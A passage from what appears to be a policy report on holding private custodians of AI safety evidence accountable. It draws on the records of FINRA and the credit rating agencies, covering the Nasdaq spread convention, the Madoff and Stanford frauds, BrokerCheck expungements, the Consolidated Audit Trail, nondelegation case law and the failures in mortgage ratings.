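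A custodian that exists only by contract with developers has no mandate from a legislature, and it may keep the reasons for its decisions as confidential as its evidence. Legislators could pass a law governing it, as they could for any private body. But they have little to measure it against if no law states its purpose, and they may not learn that it has failed if it never has to publish its reasons.

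### Letting outsiders object

A legislature may also act slowly, or overlook a harm that falls on a small group. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue for *public contestability*, meaning that people outside an AI company can collectively challenge decisions they think go against the public interest, and that the system responds to those challenges. They doubt that company-run consultations are enough. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. In such exercises, the company usually controls which questions people answer and what happens to their recommendations.

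Cohen and Suzor argue that contestability requires that people can organize, that no single body holds all the power, and that challengers have independent sources of information. They are writing about developers, but the same conditions make sense for custodians. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because outsiders would need some of the evidence that the custodian exists to keep confidential.

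A public register could list the custodian's decisions, and a panel with security clearance could read the evidence on outsiders' behalf. Some regulators already work with consumer panels that have a legal mandate to represent the public. According to *Calling Regulators to Account*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, these panels can be important but vary in capacity and struggle to stay independent while working closely with the regulator. A panel on AI safety data also could not tell the public much about why it was satisfied.

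### Five accountability questions

This literature suggests five questions to ask of any custodian. Which forum does it answer to, and does that forum represent those who delegated the power or those whom the power affects? What must it explain to the forum, and does the forum have the right to ask for more? Who can overrule it before harm is done? What can it lose, such as money, access, a licence or its leaders' jobs? Can affected outsiders challenge it? The last question comes from the participation model and the work on contestability.

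Suppose four developers set up a nonprofit called the Evidence Trust to store their test results. The Trust may warn the government when it believes a model is dangerous.

| Question | Answer for the Evidence Trust |
|---|---|
| To whom does it answer? | A board that the four developers appoint |
| What must it show them? | Its full files and the reasons for each decision; the public gets a short annual report |
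| Who can overrule it? | The board, which can stop a warning before it goes out |
| What can it lose? | Its funding and its access, if the developers withdraw |
| Can affected outsiders challenge it? | No, and they do not know which decisions it has made |

The Trust is highly accountable, but only to the companies whose models it might have to warn about.

A legislature could change most of these answers by licensing the Trust and putting it under an agency. If the agency could read the files, send out warnings the board had blocked, and revoke the licence, the Trust would be accountable to officials who ultimately answer to voters. Outsiders still could not challenge the Trust unless the law also gave them a right to complain and enough information to use that right.

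## What does FINRA's record show about private regulators?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit corporation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms and punishes violations. It is also a custodian of data, since it keeps the disciplinary records of individual brokers and helps run a database of stock-market orders. Congress put this kind of private regulator under a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), long before anyone proposed doing so for AI. FINRA and its predecessor failed badly several times under the SEC's supervision, so their record is a good test of how much that kind of supervision achieves.

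### A private regulator with a public supervisor

When Congress created the SEC in 1934, the agency had no practical way to police the thousands of dealers who traded outside the stock exchanges. The Maloney Act of 1938 let those dealers form associations that would register with the SEC and discipline their own members. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role in self-regulation to a loaded shotgun behind the door. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939 and never had a real rival. Membership was voluntary at first, but in 1983 Congress required nearly every firm that deals with the public to join. In 2007 NASD took over the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and renamed itself FINRA.

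FINRA must send proposed rules to the SEC, which normally publishes them for comment before approving or rejecting them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's existing rules. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, which considers the case afresh, and then to a federal appeals court. In an extreme case the SEC can remove FINRA's officers or revoke its registration.

Outsiders have fewer rights with FINRA than with a government agency. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request an agency's records, does not cover FINRA. A journalist can read a proposed FINRA rule and the comments on it, but cannot demand the file of an inspection that went wrong. Most of the duties in the Administrative Procedure Act don't apply to FINRA either. Courts have generally held that FINRA is not part of the state, so most constitutional limits on government don't apply to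 it.

### How Nasdaq's dealers kept spreads wide

In the early 1990s NASD both owned and regulated the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers posted a price at which they would buy each stock and a higher price at which they would sell it, and they earned the difference, or spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and then sold them lost $125 to a spread of one eighth, and $250 to a spread of a quarter.

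In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 of the most actively traded Nasdaq stocks in 1991. If dealers had been competing freely, prices ending in an odd eighth (such as 3/8) should have been about as common as other prices, as they were for similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges. But dealers hardly ever quoted odd eighths in 70 of the 100 Nasdaq stocks, which kept the spread at a quarter of a dollar or more. Christie and Schultz considered innocent explanations, such as differences in trading costs, and concluded that they could not rule out tacit collusion.

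The dealers' reaction was more incriminating than the original pattern. Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994, and dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths almost at once. In a follow-up paper with Jeffrey Harris, Christie and Schultz found that spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half. If dealers' real costs had required a quarter-dollar spread, spreads would not have fallen so quickly.

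The SEC published a report on its investigation of NASD in August 1996. It described how dealers had a convention of avoiding odd-eighth quotes and pressured those who broke it. NASD officials had heard about the convention by 1990 but had not pursued it, and dealers had too much influence over NASD's affairs. The SEC censured NASD, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million on surveillance and enforcement over five years and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its governing board.

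Economists say a regulator is *captured* when it comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. Firms usually have to work to capture a regulator, by lobbying or promising jobs. A self-regulatory organization is at risk from the start because the industry funds it and has seats on its board.

NASD had the evidence, since its own system carried the quotes. Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because a research database outside NASD held the same quotes. Of the four premises of custodial power, NASD had discretion over what to investigate but not exclusivity, so the public eventually found out.

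### Madoff and Stanford

FINRA regulated brokerage firms owned by Bernard Madoff and R. Allen Stanford. In December 2008, Madoff confessed that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Two months later, the SEC accused Stanford of selling fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. InvestmentNews' *Finra must review its exam process for broker-dealers* (2009) put that fraud at $7.2 billion.

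According to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, FINRA or NASD had examined Madoff's brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, and its trading every year since 1997. These examinations tended to cover the firm's finances, internal controls and trading, but Madoff ran the fraud through his advisory business, which was largely outside FINRA's jurisdiction.

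FINRA asked a special committee to find out what had gone wrong. Charles Bowsher, a former head of the federal government's audit office, chaired it. In its report (FINRA, 2009), the committee found that several sources had warned FINRA about Stanford's certificates between 2003 and 2005. Staff dropped the matter, partly because they doubted that the certificates counted as securities under federal law. The committee also found that examiners had come across facts about Madoff that they should have followed up.

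The committee wanted inspections to focus on detecting fraud and FINRA's jurisdiction to be widened. It also told FINRA to end its "near-total reliance" on data that member firms supplied, Investment Executive reported. Madoff's paperwork was false, so an inspector might not have learned much by reading it more carefully. Asking the central securities depository whether he held the shares he claimed would have exposed him. Evaluators of AI systems can make the same mistake when the developer chooses what they see.

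FINRA's ties to the industry do not seem enough to explain its failures, even though Madoff had once chaired Nasdaq, because the SEC had no such ties and did no better. The SEC inspected Stanford's brokerage for five days in October 2004, according to an exhibit released by the SEC Office of Inspector General. The inspectors reported a problem under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, and noted a referral to the enforcement staff, but the SEC did not sue Stanford until February 2009. The SEC had also received repeated complaints about Madoff, and its Office of Inspector General later hired outside consultants to assess how the agency's inspectors had handled them.

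Capture therefore explains the Nasdaq case much better than it explains these two. Narrow jurisdiction, reliance on the firm's own documents and slow follow-up can make a public inspector fail as easily as a private one.

### Deleting complaints from BrokerCheck

FINRA's best-known database holds brokers' employment and disciplinary histories. The public can read parts of it on a free website, BrokerCheck. The *2023 Expungement Study* (2023) notes that FINRA and government regulators encourage investors to look up a broker there before hiring one. Many entries are unproven customer complaints.

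A broker can ask to have a complaint deleted, a process FINRA calls expungement. Arbitrators in FINRA's own forum hear the request, and a court must confirm the result. FINRA's *Expungement Discussion Paper* (2022) lists three grounds: the complaint is factually impossible or clearly erroneous, it is false, or the broker was not involved in the alleged misconduct. Expungement was supposed to be an "extraordinary remedy", according to the paper.

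In practice, expungement became fairly ordinary. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) studied 6,660 requests from 2007 to 2016, which covered about 12% of the misconduct allegations that customers and firms had reported. According to its abstract, arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits. An earlier version of the paper put the success rate for all attempts at 70%.

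The hearings were often one-sided. A customer who had already settled with the firm had little reason to return and oppose the deletion. Brokers could also file the request against their own employer, which had no reason to defend the complaint and might also want it deleted. An 84% success rate would be fine if brokers disputed only false complaints, so judging it requires knowing whether arbitrators deleted the right ones.

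Brokers with a past expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. But the average broker has never had a complaint to expunge, so this comparison alone proves little. The earlier version of the study found that failed requests predicted misconduct more strongly than successful ones, so arbitrators evidently had some ability to tell the cases apart.

Honigsberg and Jacob's stronger evidence uses the random assignment of arbitrators. Some arbitrators are more lenient than others, so two brokers with similar records can get different results by luck. Comparing such brokers, they found that those who got an expungement were more likely to reoffend than those who were refused one. This may be because a clean record makes it easier to win clients, or because the broker worries less about the next complaint. The estimate applies mainly to borderline cases,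 in which the choice of arbitrator changed the outcome, so it doesn't imply that FINRA should keep plainly false complaints on brokers' records.

Lawyers who represent investors reported a surge in expungements after the study period. Their association counted 59 successful expungements in 2015 and 545 in 2018 (Welsch, 2021, *Investor Complaints Are Being Erased From Advisor Records. Why That’s a Problem*). It must have counted more narrowly than Honigsberg and Jacob, whose figures imply an average of roughly 470 a year up to 2016, so the size of the increase is uncertain. InvestmentNews' *The broker’s case for a chance at a clean record* argued that the process was unfair to brokers and rejected the idea that deletion was too easy.

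FINRA proposed a special roster of arbitrators for these requests but withdrew the proposal from the SEC in May 2021. Investment Advisor (2022) reported that FINRA was also considering taking the decisions away from arbitrators altogether. The SEC approved revised rules in 2023. For requests that brokers bring separately from a customer's case, FINRA now picks three specially trained arbitrators at random, and all three must agree. Brokers face deadlines, and state regulators can take part in the hearing. These changes address the one-sidedness directly, but the Honigsberg and Jacob data end too early to show whether they worked.

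BrokerCheck shows that a custodian can also delete evidence, a power the earlier discussion of silence left out. A custodian that withholds evidence may release it later, or a court may order it to. Once FINRA deletes a complaint, state regulators and the public lose it, and later researchers have less evidence with which to check FINRA's judgement.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

FINRA's other major data role is in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In May 2010 a "flash crash" briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off American share prices. Regulators could not readily reconstruct it, because each exchange kept its own records in its own format, and some kept none. Gensler (2023), then the SEC's chairman, described the regulators' view as fragmented. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a single system, and it approved their plan in 2016. According to an SEC notice (2026),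 the system covers customer and order information across all markets, from the moment an order begins, through any routing, change or cancellation, to the trade itself.

The exchanges and FINRA own the system through a private company, CAT LLC, which has 29 participants. According to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*, an organization that FINRA oversees operates the system, and no other source gives regulators comparable data. The SEC can use the data, so the private owners have not kept it from the government. Most disputes have been over privacy and money.

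Brokers objected that they had to pay for a system they did not control. The SEC approved a funding model in September 2023, and an industry group quoted in CFO Brew's *SEC approves funding proposal for CAT* (2023) calculated that brokers would bear over 80% of the cost. On 25 July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the SEC's approval. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the main reason was that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their share on to brokers. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reported that the court delayed the effect of its ruling so that the SEC could do the economic analysis it had skipped.

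The ruling left the custodian short of money. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) projected $156 million of costs and no revenue. A reserve of $119 million would have run out around the end of September. On 16 March 2026, the SEC approved a two-year replacement funding plan that splits the cost of each trade equally between an exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

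Regulators have also made the database smaller. It no longer receives personally identifiable information, whose collection conservative critics had called invasive. Eleven days after approving the new fees, the SEC (2026) let the owners delete all data more than three years old to save money, so investigators will have less data on schemes that take longer than that to surface.

Private control may soon end. On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the system and to pay its own costs with money from Congress. According to Katten's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC reasons that regulators still need the data, but that dividing control among 29 owners has made the system hard to run. Brokers had asked for this change. SIFMA, their trade association, complained of "insular decision making" and cost overruns in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*.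 The proposal is open for comment, so the private company remains in charge for now.

This would reverse the shift that the relocation argument describes, moving custody of decisive data from private hands to an agency that answers to elected officials. It was possible because the SEC had ordered the system's creation and could rescind the rule behind it. No agency has that power over the information that AI developers exchange through the Frontier Model Forum.

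### How much power can Congress give a private body?

American courts test arrangements like FINRA under the *private nondelegation doctrine*. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and representatives of most miners set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that this gave some businesses power over others whose interests might conflict with theirs.

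Congress tried again with a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers were subordinate to the commission and the commission set the prices. Since then, private bodies have generally been allowed to help govern if a public agency has the final say.

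Judges disagree about how much government supervision a private regulator needs. The sharpest dispute is over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress created in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it and takes public comment before approving its annual budget. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that the FTC had too little control over the Authority's rules, and Congress promptly let the FTC change them. The Fifth Circuit accepted the revised rulemaking process in 2024 but still objected to the Authority's power to investigate and punish, while the Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the law.

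In June 2025, the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider their rulings in light of its decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. That case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private company estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set what carriers pay. The Court upheld the scheme because the company only advises the Commission, which makes the decisions.

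The new precedent did not settle the racing dispute. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in December 2025, and the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement powers again on 11 June 2026 (Mondaq, *HISA Federal Litigation Update*). The Fifth Circuit held that *Consumers' Research* left its earlier reasoning intact (Foretek 2026, *5th Circ. Says FTC Can't Outsource Horse-Racing Enforcement*). One side thinks it is enough that the agency can reverse a punishment afterwards, while the other thinks that investigating and charging people is itself government power, which an agency must direct while it is happening.

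FINRA faced a version of this objection in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. It had sanctioned Alpine, a brokerage, in 2022, and later began fast-track proceedings to expel it. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business before the SEC reviewed the case. On 22 November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that expelling Alpine before SEC review probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine, and barred FINRA from doing so. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) notes that the court refused to block the rest of the proceeding. The ruling, which Notice & Comment's *The D.C. Circuit Clips One of FINRA’s Wings* calls narrow, left open whether FINRA as a whole has too little supervision. The Supreme Court docket for *Alpine Securities Corporation, Petitioner v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, et al* (2025) shows that on 2 June 2025 the justices declined to hear Alpine's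 appeal.

People have continued to challenge FINRA's authority in court. In *Smith v. SEC*, the owner of a brokerage argued that FINRA could not punish him because he had never registered with it. FINRA had found that he misled four people who invested $130,000. The Sixth Circuit ruled against him in 2026 because the statute covers people who control a member firm. But *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that the majority added that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial if he had asked in time. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that another broker asked the Supreme Court in October to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines.

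A case in the Fourth Circuit shows how slow the SEC's review can be. New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes the case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker. The account comes from an opponent, an advocacy group that wants the courts to end FINRA's enforcement powers. FINRA took four years to investigate and penalize Black, the SEC took another four to decide his appeal, and a second round took two more, for a total of ten years. The group also says that SEC commissioners usually know nothing about FINRA's cases while they are under way.

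On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of the legal protections for the independence of federal regulatory agencies, according to *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (Totenberg, 2026). The ruling seems likely to apply to the SEC, which supervises FINRA. If it does, FINRA's supervisors now answer more directly to an elected president. This strengthens elected oversight of FINRA, but it also weakens the claim that a supervised private body keeps information at a distance from whoever is in power.

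A licensed AI verifier would probably face the same test if its findings bound developers. But the test has a large gap, because courts applying it look mainly at who makes the final decision and much less at who supplies the evidence. The biased custodian in the earlier persuasion example shaped what officials approved, although it had no legal authority. A court applying *Sunshine Anthracite* could well have found it sufficiently subordinate to those officials.

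### The case for FINRA

FINRA's defenders can point to the amount of work it does. At the end of 2008, it oversaw 4,895 firms and 664,975 registered brokers, according to InvestmentNews. FINRA told the Senate that it carried out more than 6,500 inspections that year in response to specific information such as complaints and tips, in addition to its routine inspections. The SEC then had roughly 3,500 employees for all its work, including reading company accounts and suing fraudsters. It could not have taken on FINRA's work without a large increase in its budget.

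The industry pays for FINRA through fees and fines, so its inspections don't depend on an annual vote in Congress. People who have worked in the industry also know its tricks. And FINRA can punish conduct that is legal but unethical, because its rules require "just and equitable principles of trade", a standard that would be awkward for a prosecutor to apply.

These advantages are real, but they are a better reason to keep FINRA than to leave it unchanged. The argument from numbers is the strongest, but it shows only that FINRA does many inspections and is little evidence of their quality. At least ten of them were of Madoff's brokerage. Expertise can also come with a conflict of interest, since the dealers who knew most about Nasdaq quotes in 1990 were the ones profiting from the convention.

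### FINRA and the five accountability questions

| Question | Answer for FINRA |
|---|---|
| To whom does it answer? | The SEC, and a board on which public members outnumber industry members; member firms elect some of the board |
| What must it show them? | The SEC can inspect its files; the public sees proposed rules and final disciplinary decisions but has no general right to records |
| Who can overrule it? | The SEC can reject its rules and reverse its punishments, and courts can review the SEC's decisions |
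| What can it lose? | Its officers, its powers or its registration, though the SEC has never revoked the registration |
| Can affected outsiders challenge it? | Firms and brokers can appeal punishments, and anyone can comment on a proposed rule; an investor cannot appeal a decision not to act |

On paper, FINRA is far more accountable than the imaginary Evidence Trust, but it is weakest on who can challenge its decisions. Brokers have three levels of appeal if they think FINRA was too harsh, but investors cannot appeal if they think it was too lenient. Suing for damages rarely helps either, because courts usually treat FINRA as immune when it acts as a regulator. Two brokerages were contesting that immunity in 2026, according to *FINRA's 'Absolute Immunity' Claim Fails, Broker-Dealers Say* (Ruscoe, 2026).

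The immunity can block lawsuits even from FINRA's own members. When NASD asked its members to approve the 2007 merger, it offered each firm $35,000 and told them that tax law prevented it from paying more. One member sued, alleging that this was false. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that NASD was immune from the suit, whether or not the statement was true.

A supervisor that mostly hears appeals will therefore learn more about excessive punishment than about missed fraud. AI custodians would probably have the same bias. A developer that thinks an evaluator has treated its model unfairly will complain, but the people a lenient evaluation puts at risk may never find out about it.

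### Was oversight missing, or did nobody use it?

As supervisor, the SEC had the power to prevent most of these failures, but it acted late. It could have investigated Nasdaq quotes at any time before 1994. It had its own warnings about Stanford and Madoff. It had approved the expungement standards and could have asked years earlier how often arbitrators were granting requests.

Some of the gaps were in the law. FINRA had little authority over Madoff's advisory business, it could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, and investors had no way to contest leniency. Congress or the SEC could have closed these gaps without abolishing FINRA, and the courts have narrowed the expulsion gap. A critic might reply that the SEC is a weak supervisor if it keeps failing to use its powers, and that it depends on FINRA too heavily to be tough with it. This is probably partly right, because the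 SEC could not revoke FINRA's registration without finding someone else to do thousands of inspections. Still, the SEC forced major changes on NASD in the 1996 settlement, once the evidence was public.

In the Nasdaq and expungement cases, researchers outside the regulators did much to expose the problems. Christie and Schultz had dealers' quotes, and Honigsberg and Jacob could trace expungement requests through public arbitration awards. Researchers have no comparable data on what happens inside frontier developers, so an agency supervising a custodian of AI safety data would have to find failures itself, for instance by comparing a random sample of the custodian's files with the developer's original records.

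## What does the record of credit rating agencies show?

Credit rating agencies can't fine or expel firms the way FINRA can with brokerages, but for decades their opinions determined which bonds American banks could buy. A credit rating is a letter grade, from AAA down to D, for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Bonds rated BBB- or better count as *investment grade*. S&P, Moody's and Fitch issue most of the ratings.

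### How an opinion acquired legal force

John Moody began publishing grades for railroad bonds in 1909, and investors bought his manuals because they found the grades useful. Regulators gave bond grades legal force during the Depression. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let banks value highly rated bonds at cost but made them recognize losses on lower-rated ones. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative.

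In 1975 the SEC decided which agencies' credit ratings would count under its net capital rule, which requires a brokerage to hold a cushion of liquid assets. The brokerage must discount the value of its bonds when it calculates that cushion. Under later versions of the rule, the discount was between 2% and 9% for investment-grade corporate bonds and 15% for other corporate bonds. To stop brokerages from relying on an obscure or lenient agency, the SEC accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" (NRSROs).

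The SEC recognized the three big agencies as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" but never defined the term or explained how another agency could qualify. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the approach as "we know it when we see it". The SEC added only four more agencies by 2000, and all four soon disappeared through mergers. Meanwhile, other regulators made ratings part of the rules for banks, insurers and money-market funds.

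### Did the agencies sell information or a licence?

Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, asked whether a AAA rating differs from a film critic's thumbs-up, and how much of the difference comes from law. A company whose bonds fall below investment grade can't ignore the rating as a studio can ignore a bad review, because it loses every buyer whom regulators forbid to hold such bonds. Partnoy concluded that the agencies were selling a "regulatory license", meaning the right to be on the favourable side of a rule, more than information.

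An agency that sells information has some accountability, because it should lose customers if it is often wrong. But customers of an agency that sells a licence need the grade whether or not they believe it, so the agency can be wrong repeatedly and still prosper.

Kisgen and Strahan (2010) measured the value of the licence. In 2003 the SEC recognized a fourth agency, the Canadian firm DBRS, which had already been rating many of the same companies. Recognition changed the legal status of DBRS's ratings but not the ratings themselves. Bond yields then moved towards the levels DBRS's ratings implied. If DBRS rated a company one notch higher than the other agencies (for example, BBB+ instead of BBB), the company's borrowing cost fell by 0.39 percentage points, or nearly $2 million a year on a $500 million bond. The effect was larger near the investment-grade boundary, as Partnoy's argument predicts.

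Partnoy was probably right about where the agencies got their power, but ratings also conveyed some information. In 1982 Moody's split its broad grades into finer ones, although nothing had changed at the companies it rated. Kliger and Sarig (2000) found that a company's bonds rose in price if its finer grade was better than investors had expected, and fell if it was worse. Regulators' cut-offs mostly used the broad grades, so regulation can't explain much of these price changes.

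The law created the reliance on rating agencies, which is one of the four premises of custodial power. Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argues in *Let the Markets Fix the Ratings Agencies* (2014) that regulators forced banks and funds to depend on a few favoured agencies and so prepared the way for the agencies' failure.

### Access to what investors could not see

The agencies also had privileged access to companies. In October 2000 the SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure stopped public companies from giving important news to favoured market professionals before everyone else. According to JD Supra, the rule exempted disclosures to rating agencies that published their ratings. A company could therefore share its confidential forecasts with Moody's, while investors saw only the resulting rating.

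This made the agencies' announcements more influential. Before the regulation, stock analysts could get private briefings too. Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005) compared share prices around rating changes before and after the regulation took effect, and found much stronger reactions afterwards to both upgrades and downgrades. The later period also included the dot-com collapse and the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, which may have made investors more nervous in general. Still, the result is consistent with investors paying more attention to a body that may know something they don't.

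Rating agencies could be wrong even with access to private company information. They rated the energy company Enron investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Enron had deceived the agencies as well as its shareholders, so some of the agencies' private information was false. Investors had no way to tell whether a rating rested on good or bad private evidence.

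Congress ended the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis, and the SEC carried this out in *Removal from Regulation FD of the Exemption for Credit Rating Agencies*. The practical effect may have been small. Gibson Dunn's *Repeal of Credit Ratings Agency Exemption from Regulation FD* (2010) points out that rating agencies were never among the recipients the regulation covers. Companies could also keep sharing information with anyone who agreed to keep it confidential.

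In December 2009 the SEC had tried a different remedy for complex securities, ending the hired agency's exclusive access to information about a deal. The bank arranging the deal had to post the information it gave that agency on a password-protected website, where other recognized agencies could use it to issue their own ratings. Few seem to have done so, probably because nobody was paying them. Giving a second custodian access to the evidence doesn't achieve much unless someone also pays it to assess that evidence.

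### The mortgage ratings

In the 2000s the agencies earned much of their money from rating mortgage securities. A bank pooled thousands of home loans and divided the claims on them into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, so a higher tranche could get a AAA rating if those below it could absorb the losses in a severe downturn. Banks then repackaged the riskier tranches of many pools into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which had AAA tranches of their own. AAA tranches sold for the best prices, and their size depended on the agency's assumptions, so lenient assumptions made the bank more money.

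The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. Only six private American companies had that rating in early 2010. In 2006, Moody's gave it to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) quotes the Commission's description of the agencies as "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

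A downgrade is a change of opinion, though, and investors may still get their money back. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) followed private mortgage securities issued up to 2008 and found that the AAA ones had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. That is a lot for a grade meant to signal almost no risk, but much less than the downgrade figure suggests. Their data do not cover CDOs, where losses were far worse.

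The evidence of leniency is also strongest for CDO ratings. Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 CDOs and found that one leading agency frequently approved a larger AAA tranche than its own model supported. These adjustments were largest where the model had supported the smallest AAA tranches, and the CDOs that received the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. If analysts had been legitimately correcting for things the model left out, those CDOs should not have done worse than the others. Griffin and Tang also found that, before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA. Taking both problems into account, they estimated that the AAA tranches had on average only the protection appropriate to BBB.

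A likely reason for lenient ratings is that issuers pay for them. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, but S&P charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, and rose to match after S&P switched. The rise was confined to bonds that promised larger fees or were of lower credit quality, where S&P had most to gain from leniency. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, companies becoming safer cannot explain the change.

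The conflict was greater for mortgage securities than for ordinary bonds because a handful of investment banks brought the agencies a steady flow of deals and could take the next one to a rival, whereas a manufacturer might sell bonds every few years. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* cites reporting that complex securities of this kind accounted for 53% of Moody's revenue by the first quarter of 2007.

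### Why nobody could make the agencies answer

Investors who lost money by trusting a rating had little chance in court. The agencies argued that ratings were opinions on matters of public concern, like newspaper editorials, and most courts gave them strong First Amendment protection. A plaintiff generally had to show that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Orange County, California, which went bankrupt in 1994, sued S&P for $2 billion and settled for $140,000.

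Courts gave less protection to unpublished ratings. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), the rating agencies asked a federal judge to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. The judge refused because the agencies had given the ratings only to a select group of investors. That was one trial court's decision, but it suggests that an AI evaluator could have less constitutional protection for a confidential report than for a public one. But people who never see the report will have trouble proving that it misled them.

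Competition did not discipline the agencies either. Investors who distrusted the big three could hire someone more careful, but a regulated buyer still needed a rating from a recognized agency. More rivals might not have helped. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied Fitch's growth into a serious competitor to S&P and Moody's in corporate ratings. They found that as Fitch's share of an industry increased, the other two gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well. This fits Gentzkow and Kamenica's theoretical finding that the effect of competition is ambiguous, with the added problem that issuers could choose which agency rated them.

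Regulators could have punished the agencies by ignoring their ratings, but hundreds of rules depended on those ratings, and each rule would have needed another measure of risk. Congress discovered how strong this dependence was in July 2010.

### The day the agencies withheld consent

Under the Securities Act of 1933, an issuer that sells bonds to the public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors read. If an accountant or engineer consents to the use of their expert opinion in the filing and the opinion proves misleading, investors can sue them. The expert then has to show that the opinion was based on a reasonable investigation. An SEC rule exempted the recognized rating agencies from this liability from the early 1980s until Section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act cancelled the exemption.

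This was unworkable because another rule required sellers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by car loans, mortgages or similar debts, to disclose a rating in the prospectus if the sale depended on getting it. With the exemption gone, they needed the agency's written consent to do so, and S&P, Moody's and Fitch refused to give it. Issuers therefore could not lawfully include the rating or leave it out.

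Public sales of new asset-backed securities stalled. Ford's finance company held back an offering and asked the SEC for help. On 22 July, one day after President Obama signed the act, SEC staff wrote that they would not recommend enforcement against issuers that omitted the ratings. The relief was due to expire in January 2011, but in November 2010 the staff extended it indefinitely. Congress did not repeal the new liability, but the agencies avoided it by keeping their ratings out of prospectuses. Buyers could still find the ratings elsewhere.

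The agencies broke no law, since the statute left them free to refuse. Their leverage was also limited, because issuers could still sell privately to large institutions, and the deadlock depended on the SEC's own disclosure rule, which its staff could waive. But within a day the SEC waived the issuers' duty to disclose, which left the agencies as safe from these lawsuits as before. A private body that a market depends on can defeat a new form of accountability by declining to take part, so legislators who want to impose liability on such a body need to have a substitute for it ready first.

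### Supervision after the crisis

Other reforms lasted longer. A 2006 law had already replaced the SEC's informal system of recognition with registration. Dodd-Frank added an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC. The Office must examine every registered rating agency each year and publish its main findings. The rating agencies must keep sales staff out of rating decisions and disclose the history of their ratings.

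The same body of law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. There is a decent argument for this ban, because a government that could change ratings might raise those of its own debt. But the ban means that examiners can check whether an agency followed its own procedures and can't object to a consistently applied method that produces bad ratings.

SEC staff found apparent violations at eight of the ten registered agencies in examinations that ended in September 2024 (SEC, 2025). An analyst at one of the big three had voted on a company's rating while owning its securities. The agency reported this itself and dismissed the analyst. A medium-sized agency failed to apply all the relevant methods to one borrower for about five years, although several committees had reviewed the rating. When examiners asked a small agency for the model outputs it had on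 file, it gave them a newly generated summary instead. No court has tested these staff conclusions. They resemble the SEC's findings a decade earlier that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods (Carrier Management, 2013).

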